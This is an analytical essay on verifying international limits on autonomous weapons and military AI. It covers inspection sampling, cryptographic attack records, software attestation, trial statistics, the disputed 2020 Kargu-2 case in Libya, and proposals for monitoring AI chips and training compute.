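*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies and the attempts to control them. It examines how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and the economy use it. Inspectors have to see more when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they are likely to see something sensitive and unrelated to the inspection when the technology is widely used.

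| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few or no inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: a "dead zone" |

Of the five technologies in the dead zone, only biotechnology has produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, with the results described above. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail for the same reasons. Five cases is a small sample, and governments had other reasons to avoid some of these agreements. But autonomous weapons may be even harder to verify than the classification implies. Inspectors can tell that a drone is military if it has a bomb under its wing, but the treaty under discussion would require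 them to distinguish between two military drones that look the same.

The missile talks of the 1960s suggest one way to make verification easier. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe emphasize that military missiles had moved into silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads, so American analysts could tell them apart. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, states can make a weapon easier to verify by changing how they build or deploy it. An army could, for instance, leave the computer needed for target recognition out of its remotely piloted drones. But few armies would willingly give up the option of making their drones autonomous in an emergency.

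### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors rarely have time to check everything. Suppose a state declares 1,000 drones and says that a person selects the target for each, but has secretly altered 50 so that no person does. Inspectors examine 58 drones at random and can always recognize an altered one. The chance that the first drone is unaltered is 950/1,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 949/999, and so on. Multiplying the 58 fractions gives about 0.05, so the inspectors find at least one altered drone about 95% of the time.

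If the state had altered only 5 drones, the fractions would start at 995/1,000 and their product would be about 0.74. The inspectors would catch the state only about 26% of the time, and would need to examine some 450 drones to get back to 95%. Such a low detection rate would be alarming for nuclear missiles, since five could destroy several cities. But five altered drones in a thousand would hardly affect a war, so a sample that reliably caught large-scale cheating might be good enough. The inspectors' ability to recognize an altered drone matters more. If they missed half of the altered drones they examined, their chance of catching a state that had altered 50 would fall from 95% to just over 75%.

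The calculation applies to the drones only at the time of the inspection. A state could leave all 1,000 unaltered, pass the inspection and install autonomous software the next morning. If each update took ten minutes, twenty technicians could finish in a little over eight hours.

Surprise inspections would help only if the technicians could not reverse the change before inspectors arrived. Under New START, the host had up to a day to bring inspectors to the base they had chosen, and could not move missiles out in the meantime. That was enough for missiles, but twenty technicians could restore the old software on every drone with most of the day left. Inspecting a sample would also reveal nothing about drones that the state never declared.

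### Which obligations are easiest to check

Some rules would depend less on software than others. The table ranks four kinds, from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Obligation | Example | What could show a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a physical type | No attack drones without a receiver for a recall command | Taking a drone apart | The software could ignore the command |
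| Limit on place or target | No autonomous attacks in towns | Where strikes land and what they hit | Investigators must still show that no person selected the target |
| Human control | A person must understand and be able to stop an attack | Records and interviews | The army holds most of the evidence |
| Testing | Realistic trials before deployment | Full test data | A certificate does not show that the trials were good |

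Rules on testing are the hardest to verify because poor testing may have no visible effect until a weapon fails, and a well-tested weapon can fail too. An attack can sometimes reveal a lack of human control, for example if a drone keeps firing at soldiers who have surrendered. But an operator could also do this deliberately, so investigators would need the army's own records to tell which happened.

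A limit on where drones may fly or what they may attack would be much easier to check if it applied to every drone. If parties agreed not to fly any armed drones within ten kilometres of a border, nobody would need to know whether a person or software was choosing the targets. But the rule would also restrict remotely piloted drones, which most governments do not want to limit.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, similarly expects negotiators to combine limits on weapons they can monitor with limits on dangerous conduct. Under rules on behaviour, other states can respond only after a violation, when people may already be dead. This is a serious drawback for a rule meant to protect civilians, though the existing law on attacks has the same weakness.

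### What the Geneva texts say about compliance

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS mostly uses rules from the lower half of the table. Its prohibitions concern a weapon's effects and do not name any physical type. Outsiders could look for breaches of its limits on targets, duration and area, but would have trouble checking its duties on human judgement, testing and training.

Under the draft, each state would essentially check itself. It would review its own weapons and could voluntarily exchange legal review practices with other states, "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information". It would also need "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have broken humanitarian law. The draft provides for no declarations of weapons, no inspectors and no international body to receive complaints.

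One exception in the draft would be particularly hard to police. States could keep prohibited autonomous weapons for training and developing countermeasures, in "the minimum quantity necessary". The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar exception for the most dangerous chemicals, but it limits each party to one tonne in total. Each party must also declare the facilities that make these chemicals and admit inspectors. The Geneva draft sets no numerical limit, and each state would decide for itself how many weapons it needed.

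States' own proposals go only slightly further. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a Brazilian paper on using an engineering standard for robotics as a basis for confidence-building measures. A common vocabulary would help armies describe their weapons consistently, but other states would still have to take the descriptions on trust. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the September 2026 preparatory meeting that human control was important but that states should decide its specific forms and methods themselves. If each state chose its own standard, inspectors would have no common standard to apply.

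Supporters of a treaty have concentrated on gaps other than verification. That August, the ICRC (2026) mainly asked negotiators to add its long-standing proposals to restrict targets. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the draft's measures on accountability and said that accountability depends on meaningful human control. Starting with the rules is reasonable, since nobody can design inspections before knowing what inspectors should look for. But if the negotiators leave verification until late 2028, they may have agreed by then on duties that nobody can check.

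### Whether an agreement needs verification

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that adversaries will find agreements on AI hard to design or sustain if they cannot verify them. In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) credits verified, legally binding agreements with helping the United States and the Soviet Union step back from the brink of nuclear war. Both works concern larger dangers than drones usually pose. The Soviet biological weapons programme is stronger evidence that verification matters, because for nearly two decades the Soviet government violated a ban it had helped to write.

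The opposing view is that CCW protocols have never depended on inspections. Under the amended protocol on mines, parties report every year on how they are carrying it out, meet to discuss the reports, and must punish people under their control who break the rules. The protocol on blinding lasers does not even require reports. States accept such rules partly to guide their own soldiers and partly because a known violation would damage their reputation. The ban on cluster munitions works in much the same way, and no party is known to have broken it by using the weapon.

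But reputation works only if somebody can discover the violation, which is easier when a weapon leaves bomblets on the ground. Vaynman and Volpe found eight technologies, including laser weapons, that states had limited without cooperative monitoring. They explain that other governments could rely on their own intelligence because the weapons were easy to distinguish from civilian equipment. A drone whose autonomy depends on its software is not easy to distinguish in this way.

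Reporting and reputation would probably be enough for states that intend to keep the rules anyway, which may be most of those that would join. They would not be enough for Poland if it had to decide whether to give up a weapon based on a Russian promise, because Polish officers could not learn from a Russian national report whether the drones across the border selected their own targets.

A treaty also needs less verification when a state would gain less by cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to zero, because a secret violation would change the balance of power less. Similarly, an army would gain less by secretly breaking a ban on autonomous attacks against people in towns than by secretly breaking a ban on all autonomous weapons. Reports, intelligence and investigations of suspicious attacks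 might be enough to maintain the narrower ban, while the broader one would probably need inspections that armies would refuse.

Better verification might not bring Russia or the United States into a treaty, since neither has made the lack of inspections its main objection.

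## How individual weapons and attacks could be checked

Inspectors cannot rule out in advance that a drone will select its own targets, because its owner can change the software after they leave. After an attack, though, they may be able to establish who selected the target. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that armies keep a sealed record of every attack by a remotely operated weapon. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) looked for software inspections limited enough for armies to accept. Inspectors could also examine the hardware, watch trials or study what an attack leaves behind.

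### Records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann's plan relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. A common hash function turns the whole Book of Genesis into 64 characters. Changing one letter would produce a completely different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the text. An army can therefore give a treaty body the hash of a record while keeping the record secret. If the army later hands over the record, the treaty body can compute its hash and check that it matches the one it was given.

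Suppose a treaty requires a person to select every target, and one party's drone destroys a truck. The steps below for checking the attack follow Gubrud and Altmann's plan and the updated version in Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024).

| When | Event | Evidence stored |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The truck appears on the operator's screen | The army records the screen and the operator's hands |
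| 14:02:31 | The operator marks the truck as a target | The command, with codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander |
| 14:02:38 | The operator orders the attack | A "glass box" at the console, a device whose design is public, stores a hash of the record and the time |
| 14:02:40 | The drone fires | A glass box on the drone stores the time, a hash of the drone's own data and the console's hash, which arrives by radio |
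| Two weeks later | Inspectors visit the base | The treaty body copies the hashes |
| Two months later | The other side alleges that the drone fired too quickly for a person to have decided | The treaty body opens an inquiry |
| Eight months later | The treaty body asks for the records | The army hands them over, and the treaty body checks them against the hashes |

If the records are genuine, they rebut the allegation. The order came two seconds before the shot, and the console's hash on the drone shows that the console and drone were in contact. The operator had been able to see the truck for 28 seconds. Under any treaty that requires human judgement, that figure would help show whether the operator had time to exercise it. A similar record from the targeting software used in Iran could have shown how long anyone examined the recommendation to strike the school in Minab.

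Altmann would let the treaty body choose which attacks to check, either at random or in response to a complaint. Very fast reactions could be grounds for suspicion, as could a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

The hashes alone reveal little. Gubrud and Altmann expected that anyone who stole the treaty body's database would find only "strings of gibberish". But the database would also hold the time of each attack, which would show how often an army was attacking. Opening a record reveals much more, including what the drone's camera can see and how its crew works. Altmann would therefore allow a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year.

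That delay makes the method less useful for national defence. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Mittelsteadt quotes, wanted verification to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to stop the other side from benefiting. An inquiry that starts reading the evidence after eight months could easily be too late for that, but it could still help hold a commander responsible for killing civilians.

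### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the glass box computed the hash, but not that the record was true. Suppose the drone's software selected the truck, and the console then generated the order automatically and attached a video of an operator's hands from the week before. The glass box would compute a hash of this false record, and the record would still match its hash eight months later.

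Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. They try to make forgery harder, for instance by requiring operators to use a physical key that carries their identity code. The treaty body could also send each console an unpredictable number to display during filming, so that an army could not reuse old video, though it could still film a soldier pressing a button that did nothing.

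A match also does not prove that the army recorded every attack. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a similar system for tracking warheads, in which each sealed entry is linked to the one before, so an owner who later changed an entry would break the chain. The same links would stop an army from quietly deleting an attack from its list, but the army could still leave the attack off from the start. Outsiders might catch some omissions. For example, if investigators documented a drone strike at 14:02 and no hash carried that time, the army would have to explain why.

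Jamming causes a more basic problem, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive the console's hash. Altmann proposes that drones that destroy themselves in the attack send their data to the control station beforehand, but this also requires a link. Armies most need autonomy when their links are jammed, so many of the most suspicious attacks would have incomplete records. A treaty that banned all autonomous attacks could treat a missing record as a violation.

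The Geneva draft would allow many autonomous weapons within limits, so there would often be no record of an operator choosing each target. An army could instead lodge a hash of the commander's orders before launch. The orders would state the area, the time limit and the permitted targets, and investigators could later compare them with where and when the weapon struck. This check would work even if the enemy jammed the drone.

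Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons. This is plausible for large drones, whose crews already routinely record their attacks. But Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that Russia and Ukraine have both built and fielded more than a million drones. At ten minutes per glass box, one inspector would need more than eighty working years to check a million drones. Putting boxes only on consoles would be far cheaper, but investigators would lose the drone's separate record of the attack.

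### Checking the software

A secure chip could confirm which program a drone is running without revealing the program. This is known as attestation, and it would work in four steps:

1. The army declares a version of the software, and inspectors keep its hash.
2. When the drone starts, the chip computes a hash of the software that has actually loaded.
3. An inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a report containing the number and the hash, signed with a secret key stored inside it.
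4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with the declared one.

The random number prevents the army from sending an old report. Mittelsteadt suggested a related device that would regularly compute a hash of a weapon's code and broadcast it to observers.

Attestation can show that a drone is running the declared program, but inspectors also need to know what that program does. Mittelsteadt would let them examine only a "verification zone", the part of the system that controls the regulated function. On a drone that fires missiles, this would be the software that releases them. Inspectors would trace where that software gets its orders. If an order to fire could come only from the operator's console, the navigation and image recognition software could stay secret.

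A small program at the edge of the zone could enforce this separation. It might accept target coordinates from the navigation software but reject an order to fire. Inspectors would then have to understand a short piece of ordinary code, which is much easier than interpreting a neural network.

Loitering munitions attack by flying into their targets. The idea suits them less well than large drones because their steering software is part of the weapon. Designers could instead put the circuit that arms the warhead in the verification zone, but an operator might arm the warhead early and leave the software to find a target. Inspectors would also have to examine the console, since a program there could send the order in the operator's name. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that armies probably could not divide their existing weapons easily, and that opening part of a system to inspectors makes it more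 vulnerable to hackers.

Both the army that installs the chip and the inspectors would have to trust it. The army needs to know that the chip will not leak secrets or let a foreign government disable the drone. The inspectors need to know that the army has not extracted the secret key, because anyone with the key could sign false reports. The army would have years to try to extract it while the drone is in its own workshops.

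Russian officers and American inspectors would probably distrust chips made by each other's countries. The two sides could design a chip together, then choose at random which copies to install and which to take apart and examine. The warhead proposal reduces a similar problem by combining hash functions from American and Russian standards, so that a weakness in one would not be enough to defeat the system. But even secure hash functions would not help if the chip reported on software other than the software flying the drone.

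Companies already use attestation on some data-centre chips. Those chips normally stay in guarded buildings, but an enemy may capture a drone's chip. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group that is cautiously optimistic about verifying AI, does not expect industry's tools to be as secure as states demand in arms control.

Inspectors could also monitor a weapon between visits. Mittelsteadt describes a sensor that would pick up the faint electromagnetic radiation a computer emits as it runs and raise an alarm if the pattern changed. In research funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, a nearly identical method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. It would be much harder to use on a battlefield, because jammers, power lines and ageing circuits affect the signal.

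Software checks are most promising for a ban on weapons that keep learning after launch. If a drone returns with software that no longer matches the declared hash, the software has changed. The army would have to show that the change was an ordinary update and declare the new version.

### Inspecting drones, consoles and crews

A physical inspection of a drone could start with its control link. Inspectors would look for a receiver or a cable connection, ask the army to demonstrate a recall command, and check that the console shows the operator enough to judge a target. A working link would show that someone can control the drone, but not that anyone does so in battle. The inspection would also reveal radio frequencies and antenna designs, which an enemy could use to jam the link.

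Inspectors could also look for specialized AI chips. Kallenborn considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though often more slowly, and may be enough for small drones. This caution seems right, since armies are buying more small drones than any other kind.

The number of operators per weapon is another clue to whether a person chose each target. On 20 May 2026 the Turkish company STM demonstrated a swarm of 20 Kargu drones with live warheads at a military exercise. According to STM (2026), the drones took off under one operator, detected and classified targets autonomously, and attacked together. Having one operator for 20 drones does not prove that nobody chose the individual targets, because a Kargu can fly for more than 30 minutes. An operator could in principle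 spend up to a minute and a half on each target and then release all 20 drones at once.

STM's description leaves unclear who chose the targets. Its general manager called the result the "fully autonomous destruction of targets", but the company also calls the targets "designated" and does not explain who designated them. The time between the targets coming into view and the attack would be better evidence. If 20 drones attacked 20 vehicles that had come into view ten seconds earlier, a single operator would have had an average of half a second to choose each target.

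Inspectors could visit bases and watch exercises. Altmann cites the Vienna Document, under which European and other states exchange information about their forces and accept observers at manoeuvres. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, called for routine inspections wherever armies develop, test, make, store or use remotely operated or nearly autonomous weapons. They argued in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. This is less true of simple weapons, and Kallenborn points out that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

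### Trials on a test range

Trials could show how reliably a weapon avoids the wrong targets. If the weapon has a probability *p* of attacking a wrong target in each trial, the chance of no such failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so observers who see no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

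If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, while a single failure in 300 trials would raise it to about 1.6%. Even a 1% failure rate could be unacceptable, since an army that made 10,000 attacks would hit about 100 wrong targets.

STM's demonstration shows why the trials must be independent. If all 20 drones attacked correctly and each counted as a separate trial, the limit on the failure rate would be about 14%. But the drones shared information about targets, so one drone's mistake could have misled the others. If the whole swarm counted as a single trial, the limit would be 95%, and the demonstration would provide almost no information about the failure rate.

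The result also applies only to the conditions tested, such as a desert at noon. Testing ten sets of conditions to the 1% level would take 3,000 trials. States would have to agree on which conditions matter, and they could start from a collection of realistic scenarios from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026) introduces the collection, which examines how autonomous weapons could comply with the law in particular situations.

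Cost is another obstacle. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, a SIPRI paper by Boulanin, recommended that states share information on weapon reviews, partly to make testing cheaper. Armies may be reluctant to share the most useful results because they would reveal a weapon's blind spots.

An army could also cheat by hiding bad results. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the army secretly ran twenty such series, it could expect about one without a failure and might report only that one. Observers would therefore need advance notice of every trial. They would also need attestation, or something like it, to know that the drones in service were running the same software as the ones they had watched.

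### Evidence after an attack

Investigators can sometimes work without the army's cooperation. Kallenborn suggests recovering flight logs, images and video from crashed drones and examining their components. A drone with no means of receiving commands was probably operating autonomously. Very fast reactions, or hundreds of drones adapting to events at once, would also suggest that people were not controlling each drone.

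Each of these clues has other possible explanations. Drones can fly in large numbers along routes that people programmed beforehand. A drone without a receiver might have been flying to a target that someone chose before launch. Investigators could rule out a fixed route if video showed the drone turning to follow a moving truck, but they would still need to know whether anyone had selected that truck. Witnesses can describe the attack and say whether soldiers were surrendering, but they cannot see what happened at the console. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

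The best-known attempt to identify an autonomous attack concerns Libya. In 2020, the Tripoli government's forces, with Turkish support, drove back those of Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

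The panel's wording is less definite than the many news reports that treated this as the first autonomous attack on people. The word "or" leaves open which weapon made any particular attack. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that unsupervised drones had killed anyone. An article reproduced in the ICRC's casebook says the panel reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result, but the panel used that phrase about Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems.

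The panel also published little evidence of autonomy. It attached no footnote to the sentence about programming, and its annex on the Kargu-2 is a one-page infographic. By contrast, it documented one cargo ship's voyages with tracking data, a fuel receipt, photographs and the crew's testimony. The difference probably reflects the panel's task of monitoring an arms embargo. Turkey violated the embargo by supplying the drones, whether or not they selected their own targets.

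Turkish officials and the manufacturer denied that the drones had done so:

- Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, said that Turkey could field the capability but never attacked a target it had not fully identified. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he also said that people controlled the drones' navigation.
- Turkish military sources gave a different account of the navigation in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021). They said that the drones flew to the area autonomously and that operators then decided on the strikes.
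- STM's chief executive said that an operator pressed a button and could cancel the attack, as EurAsian Times reported.

All of these people had an interest in denying the allegation, but the panel published nothing that disproves their account of who chose the targets. The Observer (Uganda)'s *Was artificial intelligence drone deployed to kill in Libya* reported that someone later recovered the remains of a Kargu-2. The drone has both manual and autonomous modes, so the wreckage could confirm the model but not which mode it was in. The evidence is fairly good that Kargu-2s were in Libya, but it does not establish that they attacked autonomously. STM's demonstration in 2026 shows what the drones can do now, which is weak evidence of what they did in 2020.

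Flight logs or console recordings could have settled much of the dispute. But a system of sealed records would have depended on Turkey to submit the hashes, and the records would have documented its use of weapons that the embargo forbade it to supply.

Even with complete records, states might still have disagreed about definitions, which UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* urged them to settle. If an officer sends a drone to attack any military vehicle on a certain road, one government might say the officer selected the targets, and another might say the drone did.

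### Which checks would support which rule

No single method would be enough for most of the rules under discussion. The table shows the most useful combinations.

| Rule | Useful combination | Available today | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person selects every target | Attack records with hashes, console inspections and evidence from the site | Recordings, hash functions and forensic methods | Glass boxes and a body to hold the hashes |
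| Limits on area, time and targets | Orders lodged before launch, compared with where and when strikes occur | Satellite images, video and investigators | A duty to lodge the orders |
| No learning after launch | Attestation before and after a mission | Secure chips in commercial computers | Chips that rival armies trust |
| A person can stop the weapon | Hardware inspection and trials of the recall command | Inspectors with experience of other weapons | Access to the weapons |
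| Realistic testing | Trials before observers, with attestation of the software in service | National test ranges | Agreed conditions and full disclosure of results |

The rule on area, time and targets needs the least new technology to check. Checking the rule that a person selects every target depends most on the army keeping an honest record. Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers still had to develop and test the glass boxes and systematically study how armies might cheat.

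Some proposed duties would remain hard to check even with all these methods. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked negotiators to keep provisions that make autonomous weapons "predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable". Trials can provide evidence of predictability and reliability, and attack records would make a strike traceable, but neither would explain why a neural network classified a particular shape as a tank.

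States could start building parts of this system without a treaty. *Verification Without a Treaty*, a UNIDIR report (Patton and Podvig, 2025), calls such work "demonstrative verification". Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording was authentic. If the US Senate committee's bill on autonomous weapons became law, American forces would have much of the record that Altmann wants, and the United States could give the hashes to an intermediary while keeping the recordings secret.

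## How computing power, training and supply could be monitored

Checks on individual weapons depend heavily on armies keeping honest records. Governments could also monitor the chips, electricity, training and people that go into an AI system. Researchers designed most of these methods for the largest civilian models, which need thousands of chips for months. The methods would reveal almost nothing about the software in a drone but might reveal something about the large models that armies use to analyse intelligence and suggest targets.

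### How inspectors could check training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the plan that most later proposals build on. Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. The final weights depend on the data and settings that the developer used, so they can serve as a fingerprint of the training. The plan has five steps:

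1. Governments track AI chips from the factory onwards, so inspectors know who owns them.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the weights in its memory and stores a hash of the copy.
3. The chip's owner keeps a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
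5. The owner produces a transcript for each hash, and the two sides check, without exposing the owner's secrets, that this training would have led to those weights.

An owner who wanted to hide forbidden training would need a false transcript that led to the same weights. Shavit expects such a transcript to be very hard to construct.

The plan would need few inspectors to catch a very large violation. Suppose the world has 10 million chips that each perform 3×10¹⁵ operations per second, and someone carries out 10²⁵ operations of forbidden training in a month. That takes about 1,300 chips, or one in every 7,800. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have saved at least one by the end of the month. Inspectors would then have to examine about 19,000 random chips a month for a 90% chance of finding the evidence. Assuming one inspector can examine 1,000 chips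 a year, Shavit calculates that 232 inspectors would be enough, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

### Why a drone's software would escape

The number of chips to inspect rises as the forbidden training gets smaller, and training for a weapon can be very small. Suppose an army trains a vision model to recognise vehicles. It uses eight chips that can each perform 3×10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly the top speed of Nvidia's A100 from 2020. The chips run for three days, or 259,200 seconds, at 30% of their top speed:

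8 × 3×10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 259,200 ≈ 2×10²⁰ operations

The European Union places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The law exempts purely military AI, but its threshold is useful for comparison. The drone's model is below the threshold by a factor of about 50,000, and the eight chips would have to run for about 440 years to reach it.

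Stricter thresholds would not help much. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. The strictest would monitor training runs of at least 10²² operations and any group of more than about sixteen H100s, an Nvidia chip faster than the A100. The drone's model would still fall below the training threshold by a factor of about 50, and eight A100s would be too few to be monitored.

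Even inspecting every AI chip in the world might not reveal the training. On Shavit's schedule, there is a 9% chance that none of the eight chips would save a copy in three days. The army could also use gaming hardware, which the plan leaves out because monitoring people's own computers would be unacceptable. Shavit acknowledges this gap and cites vision models for terrorist drones as an example of the harm small-scale training can cause. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

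Monitoring is more likely to detect decision-support systems, because some use large commercial models. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, for example, was about the terms for using such models. But software like Lavender may not need a large model.

### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at the US think tank RAND, deals with AI work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to establish four things: that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large jobs, and that there are no hidden data centres. Someone trying to cheat would need to get past only the weakest of these checks. The paper describes six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could in principle be used to check all four.

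| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the programs and data they process | Basic versions exist, but are probably open to hacking | Inspectors may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices copy some of the traffic between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Needs development | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
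| Physical sensors | Readings such as power use show how much computing took place | Needs development | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Usable soon | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | Other governments cannot easily check the findings |

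Security features in the chips would give the most precise evidence, but they would be the hardest to repair. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps and sensors avoid much of this problem because technicians could add some versions to existing machines.

The layers that rely on staff work best when many people know about a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model. If each independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it. For a team of ten training a drone's vision model, the chance would be less than 10%. In 2018 Google employees revealed that the company was helping the Pentagon to analyse drone footage under Project Maven, and thousands signed a letter of protest. People in a Russian or Chinese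 military laboratory would take a far greater risk by speaking out.

### How soon the methods could be ready

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could do so after five years of serious effort. But for AI weapons, it rates verification as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same effort. It estimates that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work.

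Harack and colleagues' plan relies on a neutral data centre that rival states would build and guard together. Machines in an ordinary data centre would produce hashes of the code and data they used. The owner would later send the encrypted originals to the neutral centre, whose computers would check them against the hashes, test whether the work followed the rules and release only the result. This would hide the owner's model from the inspectors and the inspectors' test questions from the owner. Harack and colleagues concede that it is not yet clear whether anyone can build a centre secure enough for this.

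Some of the technical work has begun. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world, which would provide raw evidence of what the chips were doing. It does not address undeclared data centres.

Ansari rates the readiness of 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. They include cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model and chips that count their own operations. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get them into enough machines. If the companies started now, they would finish between 2032 and 2034, well after the Geneva drafting is due to end.

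The two forecasts are compatible, because the faster one depends mainly on features that some chips already have and on equipment outside the chip. Both are estimates of what engineers could do if governments wanted it done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explicitly assumes committed support from the main decision-makers, which does not exist for military AI.

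### Finding hidden data centres

Inspectors can check only the data centres they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden data centres the hardest part of the problem, because smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 30% of that in practice.

| Size in H100s | Power use | What is visible from outside | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations |
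|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | 39 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 13 months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | More than 10 years |

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it, even though their owners were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government put its chips underground, outsiders could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. According to the table, even a site with 10,000 could pass the EU's threshold in under six weeks.

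Small sites are no easier to find through electricity records. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 150 kilowatts, according to figures in Ansari's paper. That would not stand out among the millions of medium-sized commercial buildings in the United States. The eight chips that trained the drone's model would draw less than 10 kilowatts, about as much as a few electric kettles.

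Public records show more about who owns chips than about where the chips are. The research group Epoch AI has located data centres that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large data centres. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for. A registry of new chips would stop this number from growing but would not find the chips already missing.

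### Military data centres and civilian models

An army that runs targeting software in a classified data centre is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors. Shavit suggests taking the selected chips to a neutral site, after removing the parts that store data. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could inspect a data centre built into a container, fit it with monitoring equipment and let the army move it to a secret location. In principle, the army could then prove that it was following the rules without revealing where the machines were. But such a container is almost impossible for outsiders to find, so the method would work only for containers that an army declared.

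Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. That makes sense for a company with little to lose from an inspection, but most armies would refuse even if they had done nothing wrong. For example, if inspectors think there is a 20% chance that an army is breaking the rules, and every guilty army and 90% of innocent ones would refuse an inspection, a refusal raises that chance only to about 22%.

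Militaries can also easily get around monitoring by adapting a civilian model for military use after training. The original training may have been large, declared and legal. Adapting the model with military data takes far less computing, and Harack and colleagues consider such changes nearly impossible to govern fully once copies have spread widely. An army could download an open model and adapt it on a few machines without appearing in any record of large-scale training.

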